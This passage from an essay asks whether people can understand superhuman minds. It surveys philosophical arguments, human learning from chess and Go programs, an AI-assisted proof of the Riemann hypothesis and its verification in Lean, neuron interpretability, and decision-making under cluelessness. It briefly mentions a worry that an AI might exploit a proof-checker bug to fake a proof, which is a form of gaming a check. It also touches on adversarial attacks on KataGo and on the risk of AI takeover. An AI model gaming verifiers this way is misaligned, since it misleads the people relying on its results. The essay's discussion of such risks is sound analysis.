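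McGinn's own example of closure is the link between the brain and consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains why it is conscious, and he considers two ways of finding it. If we look inward, we find our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. We can also study the brain itself, but nothing about the cells and signals we see there would lead us to suspect that they produce experience.

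McGinn also uses the example of a bat. A complete theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces its experiences. McGinn thinks that nobody could understand this theory without grasping what those experiences are like, which humans can't do, so at least part of it must be closed to us. This assumes that people can't understand a theory about an experience they can't imagine, which is doubtful. A physicist who has been deaf from birth can understand exactly why two notes clash. McGinn would answer that the physicist still lacks the part that matters, but then his argument depends on counting the experience itself as part of the explanation.

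Nagel was more hopeful than McGinn. In 1974 he wrote that we can't understand the claim that consciousness is physical because we have no idea "at present" how it might be true. He later described his position as fairly close to McGinn's "but without his pessimism".

### Questions nobody can ask

We may at least be able to recognize some of the things we can't understand. McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could never conceive of atoms, but it might notice that ice melts and, unlike a goldfish, remain puzzled forever about why.

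In an essay built around twelve questions, the physicist David Wolpert (2022) asks what we can ever learn about things we can't conceive of. He gives the example of a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature that can't conceive of a question, let alone an answer. He also wonders whether it is a lucky coincidence that human language and mathematics seem able to describe all of reality. They may only seem able to because we can't conceive of the parts they leave out.

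Wolpert doesn't claim to know that such parts exist, but he points to one definite restriction, which is that all human mathematics and science consist of finite strings of symbols. There are only as many finite strings as whole numbers, and Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. Nearly all real numbers therefore have no name, formula or description of their own. But a superintelligence that stored its thoughts as bits would be restricted in the same way. The restriction would separate us from other minds only if some of them could think in something other than finite strings, and nobody knows whether physics allows that.

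Both Wolpert and McGinn reason from the limits of other species to our own. This argument is quite persuasive in showing that we probably have some limits, but less so in showing that our limits resemble an animal's, because humans may differ from other animals in the respect that matters. Before the 1940s, every calculating machine in use could do only a fixed range of tasks. Someone who had studied them all might have concluded that the next one would be the same, but engineers then built computers that could run any program. Boudry and colleagues suggest that human thought may differ from animal thought roughly as those computers differed from earlier machines.

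They also imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens would have found minds that had evolved to deal with medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, and might have reported that humans would never understand curved space or quantum physics. Human brains have changed little since then, but physicists now work with both.

### What goldfish lack

Hanson rejected the goldfish comparison in his 1998 symposium. He thought it assumed that minds can be ranked on a single line of intelligence, and that none can understand one much further along. In his view, understanding another mind depends mostly on whether you can think abstractly and how much you know about minds in general. Goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly, whereas humans can, and also have a general language and several sciences of the mind. Hanson allowed that the best account of future minds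 might require concepts not yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us.

Fish may be less limited than he supposed. In 2022 Vera Schluessel and colleagues reported teaching cichlids and stingrays to add one to a number of shapes if the shapes were blue and to subtract one if they were yellow. If even fish have some ability to think abstractly, they may differ from us only in degree, and other minds could have much more of that ability than we do.

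However, the fish worked with numbers up to five, while a child who learns to add one soon realizes that counting can go on forever. This open-endedness is probably a better basis for Hanson's argument than abstraction. It also makes the goldfish a poor model for humans faced with superhuman ideas. Nagel's nine-year-olds are a better model because they can talk, count and follow an explanation but still miss a great deal.

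### Tools for thinking

Humans can also extend their minds. Nobody can see X-rays, but film makes them visible. Boudry and colleagues argue that writing, mathematics, computers and other people extend thought in a similar way. No scientist could work out the behaviour of the climate unaided, and probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but large groups with good equipment have managed both.

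One of their examples is the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. People can't picture it as they can a cube, but they can easily count its parts. A line segment consists of two end points and one stretch of line between them, which we can write as 2 + x. Multiplying three of these together, one for each dimension of a cube, gives

(2 + x)³ = 8 + 12x + 6x² + x³

These are the cube's 8 corners, 12 edges, 6 faces and one interior. A tesseract needs one more multiplication:

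(2 + x)⁴ = 16 + 32x + 24x² + 8x³ + x⁴

A four-dimensional cube has 16 corners, 32 edges, 24 square faces and 8 cubes, which enclose its four-dimensional interior. With the notation, the fourth dimension is no harder to work with than the third.

Boudry and colleagues say that we have "representational access" to the tesseract because we can describe it accurately, even if we lack "imaginative access", an intuitive grasp of the description. Similarly, quantum mechanics gives extremely accurate predictions, but Richard Feynman thought it safe to say that nobody understood it. People can also intuitively grasp a theory that is false, such as Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre.

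Vlerick and Boudry use this distinction against McGinn. He concludes that the true theory of consciousness is out of reach, but his evidence is mostly that he finds the problem bewildering. At best this shows that we would find the theory bewildering too. Scientists might still discover it, test it and use it, as they have with quantum mechanics.

A sense of bewilderment can also fade. When people first heard that the Earth moves, or that solid objects are mostly empty space, the ideas seemed absurd. Experienced physicists develop a feel for quantum mechanics and can often tell that a result is wrong before checking the calculation. Boudry and colleagues therefore expect that if science has a limit, progress will get slower and more expensive but never reach a point where it has to stop.

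Their reply works better against McGinn than against Vinge. People might have an accurate theory of a superhuman mind but be unable to grasp it, so they could predict the mind's behavior without understanding it. Many people would say that such a mind was still beyond human comprehension.

The idea of an extended mind also needs some restriction. A tool extends someone's understanding only if that person can do more with it than pass on the result, such as finding mistakes or applying the idea to a new case. A goldfish and an accountant can together complete a tax return, but we wouldn't say that the goldfish understands tax law, since it contributes nothing. People who hand a machine a question and can't follow its answer are in much the same position.

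### The argument from universal machines

Damien Sullivan, another contributor to the 1998 symposium, argued that there can't be a mind whose thoughts we are intrinsically unable to understand. His reason comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described simple machines that read and write symbols on a tape by following fixed rules. He showed that one of them, the universal machine *U*, can imitate any of the others:

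U(p, x) = Mₚ(x)

Here *p* is a description of the machine Mₚ and *x* is the input. Given the description, *U* produces whatever Mₚ would have produced.

A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the same rules as *U*. Sullivan inferred that if a superhuman mind is a kind of computer, it can differ from us only in speed and memory. He compared it to a computer with 16 megabytes of memory and us to one with 4 kilobytes, both of which are unlike a wristwatch. A superhuman mind might find advanced mathematics as obvious as counting and could discover more of it faster. Sullivan thought a broad-minded human with enough time could still follow, but he admitted that he might never know if he was wrong.

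The physicist David Deutsch argued for a similar view in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage that *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* reproduces. He was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be as far beyond our brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper did for centuries. If something else prevents us from understanding, he argued, Rees is in effect claiming that the world has no explanation. Deutsch considers that no better than an appeal to the supernatural, and writes that we might as well have kept the Greek myths if we were willing to believe in a realm that only superhumans could explain.

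In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch about AI, and Deutsch added an argument about special hardware. He imagined aliens who understand something because their brains have a part that ours lack. He argued that this part can only take in signals and send out others, so an artificial device could compute the same signals. A person with the device connected to their brain could then understand the same thing as the aliens.

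### Following the rules without understanding

A universal machine can reproduce what another machine does, but someone who carries out the steps may not understand them. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person uses the rulebook to work out which symbols to pass back, and these form excellent answers. Searle thought this proved that running a program can't produce understanding.

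Many philosophers reply that the whole system of person, rules and paper understands Chinese, but both sides agree that the person doesn't. Someone who worked through a superhuman mind's thoughts by hand wouldn't understand them either. The work would also be impractically slow. By one middling estimate, a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At one operation a second, a person would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of that activity.

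A reader commenting on Deutsch's argument gives the example of the Ackermann function, which mathematicians define in three lines:

A(0, n) = n + 1

A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)

A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))

A(3, 3) is only 61, but A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, and the observable universe doesn't contain enough matter to write out A(5, 5). A reader with endless paper and time could compute it, but would not understand the result by doing so. A mathematician can also see from the three lines why the values grow so quickly, and prove that the calculation always ends, without computing A(5, 5).

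Deutsch distinguishes explaining from computing, and calls people "universal explainers" as well as universal computers. But Turing's proof is only about computing, so Deutsch needs another reason to think that we can understand every explanation. He argues that otherwise the world would not be explicable, which assumes what he has to prove. McGinn thinks that consciousness has a natural explanation, which some other kind of mind might understand even if ours can't. Deutsch has a better point about particular cases, since anyone who gives up on a hard problem can call it a mystery, but it may still be true that some explanations are beyond us.

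### Whether more memory would be enough

Sullivan and Deutsch treat speed and memory as minor differences. Patel doubted that people could expand either so easily, and Deutsch accepts that some problems would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. A proof that nobody could finish reading is closed to us in practice, even if each step is simple.

Limited memory can also restrict which ideas people can grasp. In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues asked academics and graduate students to interpret graphs in which several factors jointly affected an outcome. They did worse with four factors than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. People normally get round this limit by combining several factors into a single concept. A chess master, for example, sees a familiar defence where a beginner sees six separate pieces.

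But some truths might involve hundreds of factors that all affect one another and can't be grouped. A mind that could hold them all at once might find such a truth obvious. We could store the details and calculate any particular case, but no human would ever see how the whole thing fits together. This seems the most plausible way a superhuman mind could understand something we can't, and it requires no mysterious new faculty.

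Deutsch could reply that we would enlarge our own memories. He told Patel that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could probably give it a fully human intellect. Few people would infer from this that apes can understand quantum theory. If we could follow superhuman ideas only after similar changes, we would be in the apes' position now. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge asked what fellow-feeling a vastly enlarged mind could have with the one it started as. Deutsch may well be right that humans could become beings who understand everything. That is compatible with McGinn's definition, which concerns one type of mind and its ways of forming concepts.

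### What each side would have to show

Boudry and colleagues want anyone who calls a problem a permanent mystery to show that no possible combination of tools, notation and collaboration, including tools not yet invented, could bring us closer to solving it. They add that McGinn's position is close to paradoxical. To know that consciousness is closed to us, he would have to know what consciousness is, how the human mind works and why the two don't match, but he says we can't know the first. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the related point that describing an unanswerable question precisely is often the start of answering it.

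However, a defender of closure doesn't have to identify a closed truth. Cantor's proof that some numbers have no names doesn't identify any of them. A similar proof might show that there are concepts humans can't form, but it would require an exact theory of how humans form concepts. McGinn has proposed part of such a theory. He thinks that we understand things by breaking them into simple elements and finding the laws by which the elements combine, and that we can't understand consciousness this way. Boudry and colleagues reply that this proposal has little connection with current research on how people think.

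Deutsch's side would have to show that every explanation can be divided into pieces small enough for a human mind, and that someone who had learned all the pieces could put them back together. The success of science so far is some evidence for this, but the theories we know are a biased sample, because they are the ones humans were able to find and teach.

Teaching would be a better test of whether an idea is closed to humans. From 1973, the psychologist Herbert Terrace and his team spent almost four years teaching sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned 125 signs, but in 1979 Terrace concluded that he had never produced a real sentence. If a far more capable mind patiently tried to explain an idea to many people, in many ways, and they all failed as Nim did, that would be good evidence that humans can't understand it. No such teacher was available when Vinge and Hanson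 argued about goldfish, but AI systems have since begun to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

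## What people have understood of superhuman machine results

Machines have outplayed the best humans at chess and Go for years, and in 2026 they began to settle famous problems in mathematics. These results partly test Vinge's comparison with goldfish, because people can try to check what a machine has found, explain why it works and use it themselves. People may manage one of these without the others. For example, most people can use a calculator's square roots and check them by multiplying, but can't explain how the calculator finds them.

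### Chess ideas taught to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach those ideas to four top grandmasters.

AlphaZero's neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers took positions in which AlphaZero had considered two continuations and preferred one. They then searched for a direction *v* in the space of those lists for which

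v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

where *z⁺* comes from positions along the preferred line and *z⁻* from positions along the rejected one. Each such direction is a candidate concept, something that AlphaZero's chosen lines have more of. To see whether a concept could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and kept the concept only if the student then did better on new positions. They also discarded concepts that human games already expressed about as well as AlphaZero's did.

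The four grandmasters first tried to solve a set of positions. They then saw AlphaZero's moves for those positions, without any explanation in words, and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four matched AlphaZero's choices more often on the new positions. One improved from 0 to 42 percent, and another only from 38 to 44 percent. There were so few positions that the smaller gain amounts to about one extra correct answer.

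The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice with unusual positions. The grandmasters learned to use the ideas but may not have been able to state them. More important for Vinge's claim, Schut and colleagues tested only concepts that another network had already learned from examples. They conclude that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is not beyond human grasp, but they showed this only for concepts that passed this filter. If AlphaZero has ideas that nobody could learn from a few examples, this method would probably have discarded them.

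### Go after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence from far more people. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to many commentators, and AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. Players later admired the move and could explain what it achieved.

In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published a study that used a superhuman program to estimate the quality of more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. Human play improved markedly after programs overtook people. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these new moves were better than the new moves of earlier years.

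A program's rating of a player partly measures imitation, since a player can score well by memorizing openings the program rates highly without understanding them. But an earlier study by Shin and two co-authors suggests that professionals did more than imitate. They did not improve clearly when they had only AlphaGo's published games, but did once they could run strong programs themselves and see how the programs evaluated alternative moves.

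Go players have also found reasons for some of the moves they copied from programs. Teachers used to warn against invading a corner early in the game, because the invader gains a little territory but gives the opponent a strong position facing the centre. Programs invaded early, and professionals now do too. They explain that the position facing the centre is worth less than players had thought.

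People have even come to understand a weakness in Go programs that the programs' own play did not reveal. In 2022 researchers trained a second program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman program, and found that KataGo misjudged large groups of stones arranged in a ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied how to exploit this and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based opponent without a computer's help.

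### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) suggests that mathematics has now had its own Move 37. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) govern how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. According to the hypothesis, every zero lies on a single vertical line in the complex plane, where the real part is one half, except for some well-understood zeros at the negative even numbers.

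On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He published no paper, and the proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. Alpöge admitted he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around it.

Its outline is nevertheless known. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides the argument into three parts:

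1. A certain weighted sum over the primes up to *x* stays below about x^(1/2 + 9ε), for any small ε, throughout windows that run from *Y* to Y^(3/2), with *Y* as large as one likes.
2. A zero to the right of the line would push the sum above that bound somewhere in those windows, so there are no such zeros.
3. Zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line, so there are none to the left either.

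Number theorists know how to carry out the second and third parts. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first, which uses "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. The proof chains together about √*x* theta lifts, so about a million when *x* is a trillion.

Michael Rubinstein (2026) wrote *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page working guide, with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. So two days after the release, a human reader could follow how the proof ends but had to rely on the Lean code for its hardest part.

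Estimates of the proof's length have varied widely. Alpöge first mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Frank Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called this a joke and said he had made the text long on purpose. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a complete rewrite more than 200 times shorter.

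| Version | Length | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean code, 20 November | 17 million lines | yes |
| Alpöge's unpublished write-up | about 60,000 pages | not known |
| Rubinstein's guide, 22 November | 265 pages | no, thirteen statements left unproved |
| Readable Lean rewriting, 25 November | 300,000 lines | yes |
| Compact Lean rewriting, 25 November | 76,000 lines | yes |

At ten seconds a line, someone working full-time would need about 23 years to read the original and about five weeks to read the compact version, though reading it at that speed would hardly amount to understanding it. The first version was therefore long mostly because it was produced in haste, and its length is little indication of how hard the ideas are.

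### How a computer certifies a proof

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that each follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Simple arithmetic shows the principle. Write S(n) for the number after *n*, so that 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(1), and allow two rules: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). Then

2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4

A program can check each equality by comparing the symbols with the rules and definitions. Nobody has to know why the author chose these steps. Checking a billion such steps would take longer but be no harder.

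Lean has richer rules, but a small part of it called the kernel does the same job. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland (2026) exported the proof as a file of about 62 gigabytes. One independent checker checked it in 28 minutes and another in just over three, on machines running dozens of processes at once.

People still have to confirm that the computer has checked the right thing. In their Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers who maintain the language and its main library of mathematics certified the proof a day after its release, on four grounds:

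- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was in the library before Alpöge's proof existed.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the proof was exactly that statement.
- Several checkers, by different programmers and in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The formal statement is only a few lines long. A mathematician who understands those lines and the definitions behind them can be confident that the hypothesis is true without reading any of the other 17 million lines.

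The checkers are programs too, and could have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. He has not seen an AI try this unless someone asked it to. He responded to the worry by writing con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

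In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer work through nearly 2,000 cases. They devised the argument themselves and used the computer only for the cases, whereas in the Riemann proof Claude also supplied much of the argument.

### Checking the wrong theorem

The proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists shows what can go wrong when a theorem's formal statement is new. Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used it successfully for half a century without knowing whether its equations define a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). In October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that they do for the "pure" theory, which contains the force carriers but no matter. This is half of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics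 Institute offers a million dollars. The other half, about the lowest possible mass of the theory's particles, is still open.

A committee of five experts, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, examined the proof. In their fourth statement in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first a bit too weak. It established that a theory with certain properties exists, but those properties didn't guarantee that the theory was Yang–Mills. The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed.

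No proof checker could have caught this gap, because every step of the proof was correct. Finding it required people who knew what Yang–Mills theory is supposed to be. In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues described comparing the proof's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal proof with an informal version. They could do this without following the whole argument, but only because humans had invented the theory. If a machine produced a theorem about new objects it had defined itself, people would first have to learn what the theorem was about.

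### New ideas and old ones

In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The evidence so far points to new connections. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, by the journalist Jay (2026), reports an analysis that found the final argument uses only 6.6 percent of the original code. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, many of them established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a comment by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who described the argument as drawing on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

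Tony Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, also finds no sign of a new kind of mathematics, and compares the approach to Deep Blue's exhaustive search in chess. He notes that he is not a mathematician and that software produced his analysis. The comparison to Deep Blue seems too dismissive. Alpöge says he pointed Claude toward an older argument by Sergei Stepanov, which settles a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and that Claude then found a substitute for the one ingredient that doesn't carry over to whole numbers. The substitute was the very long chain of theta lifts. Theta lifts are familiar, but using √x of them in a row is not, and mathematicians usually call an idea of that sort a new connection.

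Kai Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is too long, broad and rough for anyone to judge yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. The Yang–Mills proof also seems to owe a good deal to existing work, since the committee found that it did not properly credit the research its construction builds on.

Other mathematicians can already use the Riemann result. Many theorems assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and they now hold without that assumption. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number *n* is prime. The test is guaranteed to work with trial values up to 2(ln n)², or about 106,000 for a 100-digit number, if a generalized form of the hypothesis is true. Alpöge's proof covers that form, so a programmer can now rely on Miller's guarantee without knowing anything about theta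 lifts.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said in November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Silvia De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, so the Lean code doesn't qualify. This is mainly a dispute about the word "proof", since the hypothesis is true either way. But they are right that mathematicians value proofs partly for insight, which the Lean code doesn't provide.

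Some of the delay comes from new publishing habits. Mathematicians have begun to release Lean code first to establish priority and write a readable account later, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted in September. Results have been easier to follow when people have published a readable paper in the usual way. Anthropic describes an earlier case in which Claude tried to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, failed, and found a smaller result along the way. Claude wrote a paper on it, and Alpöge and a colleague studied how the result related to earlier work. Interest in the full proof is strong. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

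Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for what he calls "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding the right proof for it. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang described a bleak version of this shift from discovery to explanation in a very short story that *Nature* published in 2000, later titled "The Evolution of Human Science". In it, enhanced "metahumans" have taken over research and share it in a form that ordinary people can't read. Human scientists haven't made an original discovery in decades and spend their careers interpreting the metahumans' published work and taking apart their inventions.

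KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* faintly echoes this when it introduces Gross's committee as a collaboration "to interpret an AI result". But Chiang's metahumans have little interest in being understood, whereas Claude helped to shorten the Riemann proof and to write Rubinstein's guide to it. Such help could make the interpreters' work much easier, or leave them less to do. It also creates a new problem, because no kernel can check an explanation.

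### Reading the machines themselves

A person might understand what an AI has produced without understanding the AI. Language models consist of artificial neurons, each of which combines numbers from other parts of the network and passes on a result. Researchers try to find out what a neuron does by collecting the passages of text that activate it most strongly and looking for something they have in common. They can then change the neuron's activity and see how the model's output changes.

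For several years most researchers doubted that studying single neurons would explain much, because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. They developed methods for finding meaningful patterns spread over many neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that single neurons are mostly understandable after all. He estimates that about 90 percent of those in one open language model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Some neurons that seemed to mix two concepts may therefore have represented one with positive activity and the other with negative activity. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, but doesn't settle whether the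 same neuron does different jobs at different times.

If these findings hold for other models, the parts of an artificial mind are less alien than many researchers feared. But understanding the parts is not enough to understand the whole, just as an engineer can know what every transistor in a computer does without knowing which program is running. Researchers can also assign a neuron a job only if they have a concept for it, so the 90 percent figure depends on what people can recognize. The remaining neurons may be doing several things at once or nothing much, but they are also where one would look for concepts that humans lack.

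### What the forecasters missed

Vinge's claim was first of all about prediction, and the Riemann proof gives it some support. In October 2026, Tao speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come around 2050, but it came about five weeks later. Williams adds that experienced forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems by the end of the year. Tao and the forecasters were well informed and were looking only a short way ahead.

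The experts were wrong about the date, but mathematicians had expected for decades that the hypothesis would turn out to be true, and hardly anyone was wrong about that. People could foresee the result but not the steps that led to it, as when a chess grandmaster beats a club player. This fits Hanson's fog better than Vinge's wall, although the experts could foresee much less than they realized.

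The cases are weaker evidence about whether people could understand a superintelligence. Grandmasters and Go players did learn from machines after the fact, as no goldfish has learned from people. But people had invented the games, and mathematicians had posed the problems and knew what would count as a solution. A few lines of Lean are enough to state the Riemann hypothesis, and a child can recognize checkmate. If a superintelligence proposed a way to run an economy, there would be no short definition of success that a proof checker could test it against, and people might disagree about whether it had worked even after living with it for years.

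## Planning for a future that may be opaque

In the 1998 symposium, Nick Bostrom pointed out a practical consequence of Vinge's strong claim. If people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to make it a good one, because they couldn't predict how their actions would affect it. They would have no grounds, for example, for thinking that making AI safer would help more than making it more dangerous.

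This doesn't refute the claim, since people might be in that position. But few who make the claim accept the consequence, and Vinge didn't. In his 1993 essay he wrote that people could still set the initial conditions and so make the outcome less harmful. That makes sense only if they can tell which conditions are better.

The claim also discourages people from trying to think about the far future. Sandberg complained that it cuts discussion short and compared it to the answer "It is the Will of God." He also thought that people who see transcension as destiny tend to feel helpless. Hanson reported that many of Vinge's fans scolded others for even trying to think past the singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

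Influencing the future also takes less knowledge than predicting it. Parents who vaccinate a child against measles can't predict the child's life at forty, but they know the child is more likely to reach that age. Likewise, people may be unable to describe a world run by superintelligences but still know that one action makes that world more likely to be good than another does. Bostrom thought people could improve the odds mainly by influencing what the first superintelligences value, which is the idea behind his track hypothesis.

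### A table with invented numbers

Even someone who suspects that the horizon is absolute seems to have an answer to Bostrom's point. If the horizon is absolute, far effects give no reason to prefer one choice over another, so people lose little by acting as if it isn't.

Suppose that preparing for the far future uses up 1 unit of value today and adds 100 units later if people can foresee enough to prepare usefully. These numbers are invented to show how the argument works.

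| | Horizon absolute | Horizon partial |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | −1 | 99 |
| Don't prepare | 0 | 0 |

If *p* is the probability that the horizon is only partial, preparing gains on average

99p − (1 − p) = 100p − 1

This is positive whenever *p* is above 1 percent, so even people who are fairly sure that Vinge's strong claim is true should prepare.

The argument resembles Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an infinite reward is supposed to justify believing in God, and it has a similar weakness. If the prize were 100 million units, a chance of just over one in 100 million would be enough to make preparing worthwhile. The reasoning in the table would then justify preparing for almost any imagined future with a large enough prize.

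The figure of 99 also assumes that people with partial foresight choose the right preparations. Suppose they choose correctly with probability *r*, and that a wrong choice does as much harm as a right one does good. The average gain is then

100p(2r − 1) − 1

If *r* is 60 percent, *p* has to be above 5 percent. If *r* is 50 percent, preparing is never worth its cost.

### Unknown effects that don't cancel

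The table's left column leaves out far effects, although preparing would certainly have some. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves examines when people can reasonably ignore effects they can't foresee.

One of her examples is helping an old lady across a road. The delay slightly changes when both of them meet other people on the way home, which changes those people's days too. Eventually this changes when some couple conceives a child, so a different child is born. Everything that child and its descendants do then follows from the decision to help, and these effects are likely to matter far more than the crossing itself.

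The unknown effects of helping someone almost certainly don't cancel out in reality. If a million independent effects each made the world better or worse by one unit, the total would typically be about 800 units from zero, and more effects would typically put it further away. But a person deciding whether to help has no reason to expect the total to be positive rather than negative. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. The unknown effects therefore add nothing to the difference in *expected* value between helping and not helping. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

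The philosopher James Lenman objected that this reasoning depends on the principle of indifference, which tells people to give equal probability to possibilities they have no evidence to choose between. The principle can produce contradictory probabilities. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour might give red a probability of one half, because the cover is either red or not, or one tenth, because red is one of ten colours on a list. Greaves replies that this refutes only a completely general version of the principle. Doctors rely on some form of it when they interpret medical trials, and the stories about the old lady match each other so exactly that it seems safe to use it there.

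An absolute horizon would put people in the helper's position. They would have no reason to think that preparing had better or worse far effects than not preparing, so it is right to leave those effects out of the table.

The harder problem is in the right column, where people can foresee a little. Greaves calls it complex cluelessness. There are some reasons to expect better far effects from one option and some to expect them from the other, with no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Evaluators count the young children it saves, but saving them also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Unlike the stories about the dictator, these arguments aren't symmetrical, so nobody can assume that they cancel out.

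Making AI obedient raises a similar problem. It should lower the risk that AI systems seize power. But in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organization Forethought point out that even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who might desert them. With obedient machines, they argue, dictators would no longer need those people. A donor who funds research on obedience may therefore be preventing an AI takeover while making dictatorship more likely.

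Greaves explores the idea that people in this position should hold a whole set of probability estimates instead of one. Suppose that *p* is one half, but that a reasonable person's estimates of what preparing would add under a partial horizon run from −50 to 100 units. After the cost of 1 unit, the average gain lies anywhere between −26 and 49. She compares three rules for deciding:

- **Liberal**: an option is permissible unless some other option is better on every estimate, so people may either prepare or not.
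- **Restrictive**: an option is permissible only if no other option is better on any estimate, so both choices are wrong.
- **Supervaluational**: if the estimates disagree about which option is best, there is no fact about which one is permissible.

She finds the supervaluational rule the most promising explanation of why such choices feel uncomfortable, since people have to choose an option even when there is no definite right answer. But she doubts that the problem is very serious, because decisions about which degree to take, whether to have children or whether to give up caffeine have the same structure, and most people make them without feeling paralysed.

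Hanson's fog is in one way worse for planners than Vinge's wall. Planners facing a wall could ignore the far future and do what seems best for the next few decades, but in a fog they have to account for distant effects whose direction they can't agree on.

### What is at stake if nobody settles the stars

The size of the prize in the table depends on how much value the far future could hold. Bostrom's best-known estimate, from his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", counts the people who could be alive at once if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has roughly 10¹³ stars. With ten billion biological humans around each star, the total would be 10²³. Bostrom also calculated that each star could power computers performing 10⁴² operations a second. If each simulated mind needed 10¹⁷ operations a second, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ of them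 at once.

A civilization that turned inward might use only one star. The table also includes a case in which its computers reach Lloyd's limit and all of the Sun's output is used to remove errors from a single one-kilogram machine.

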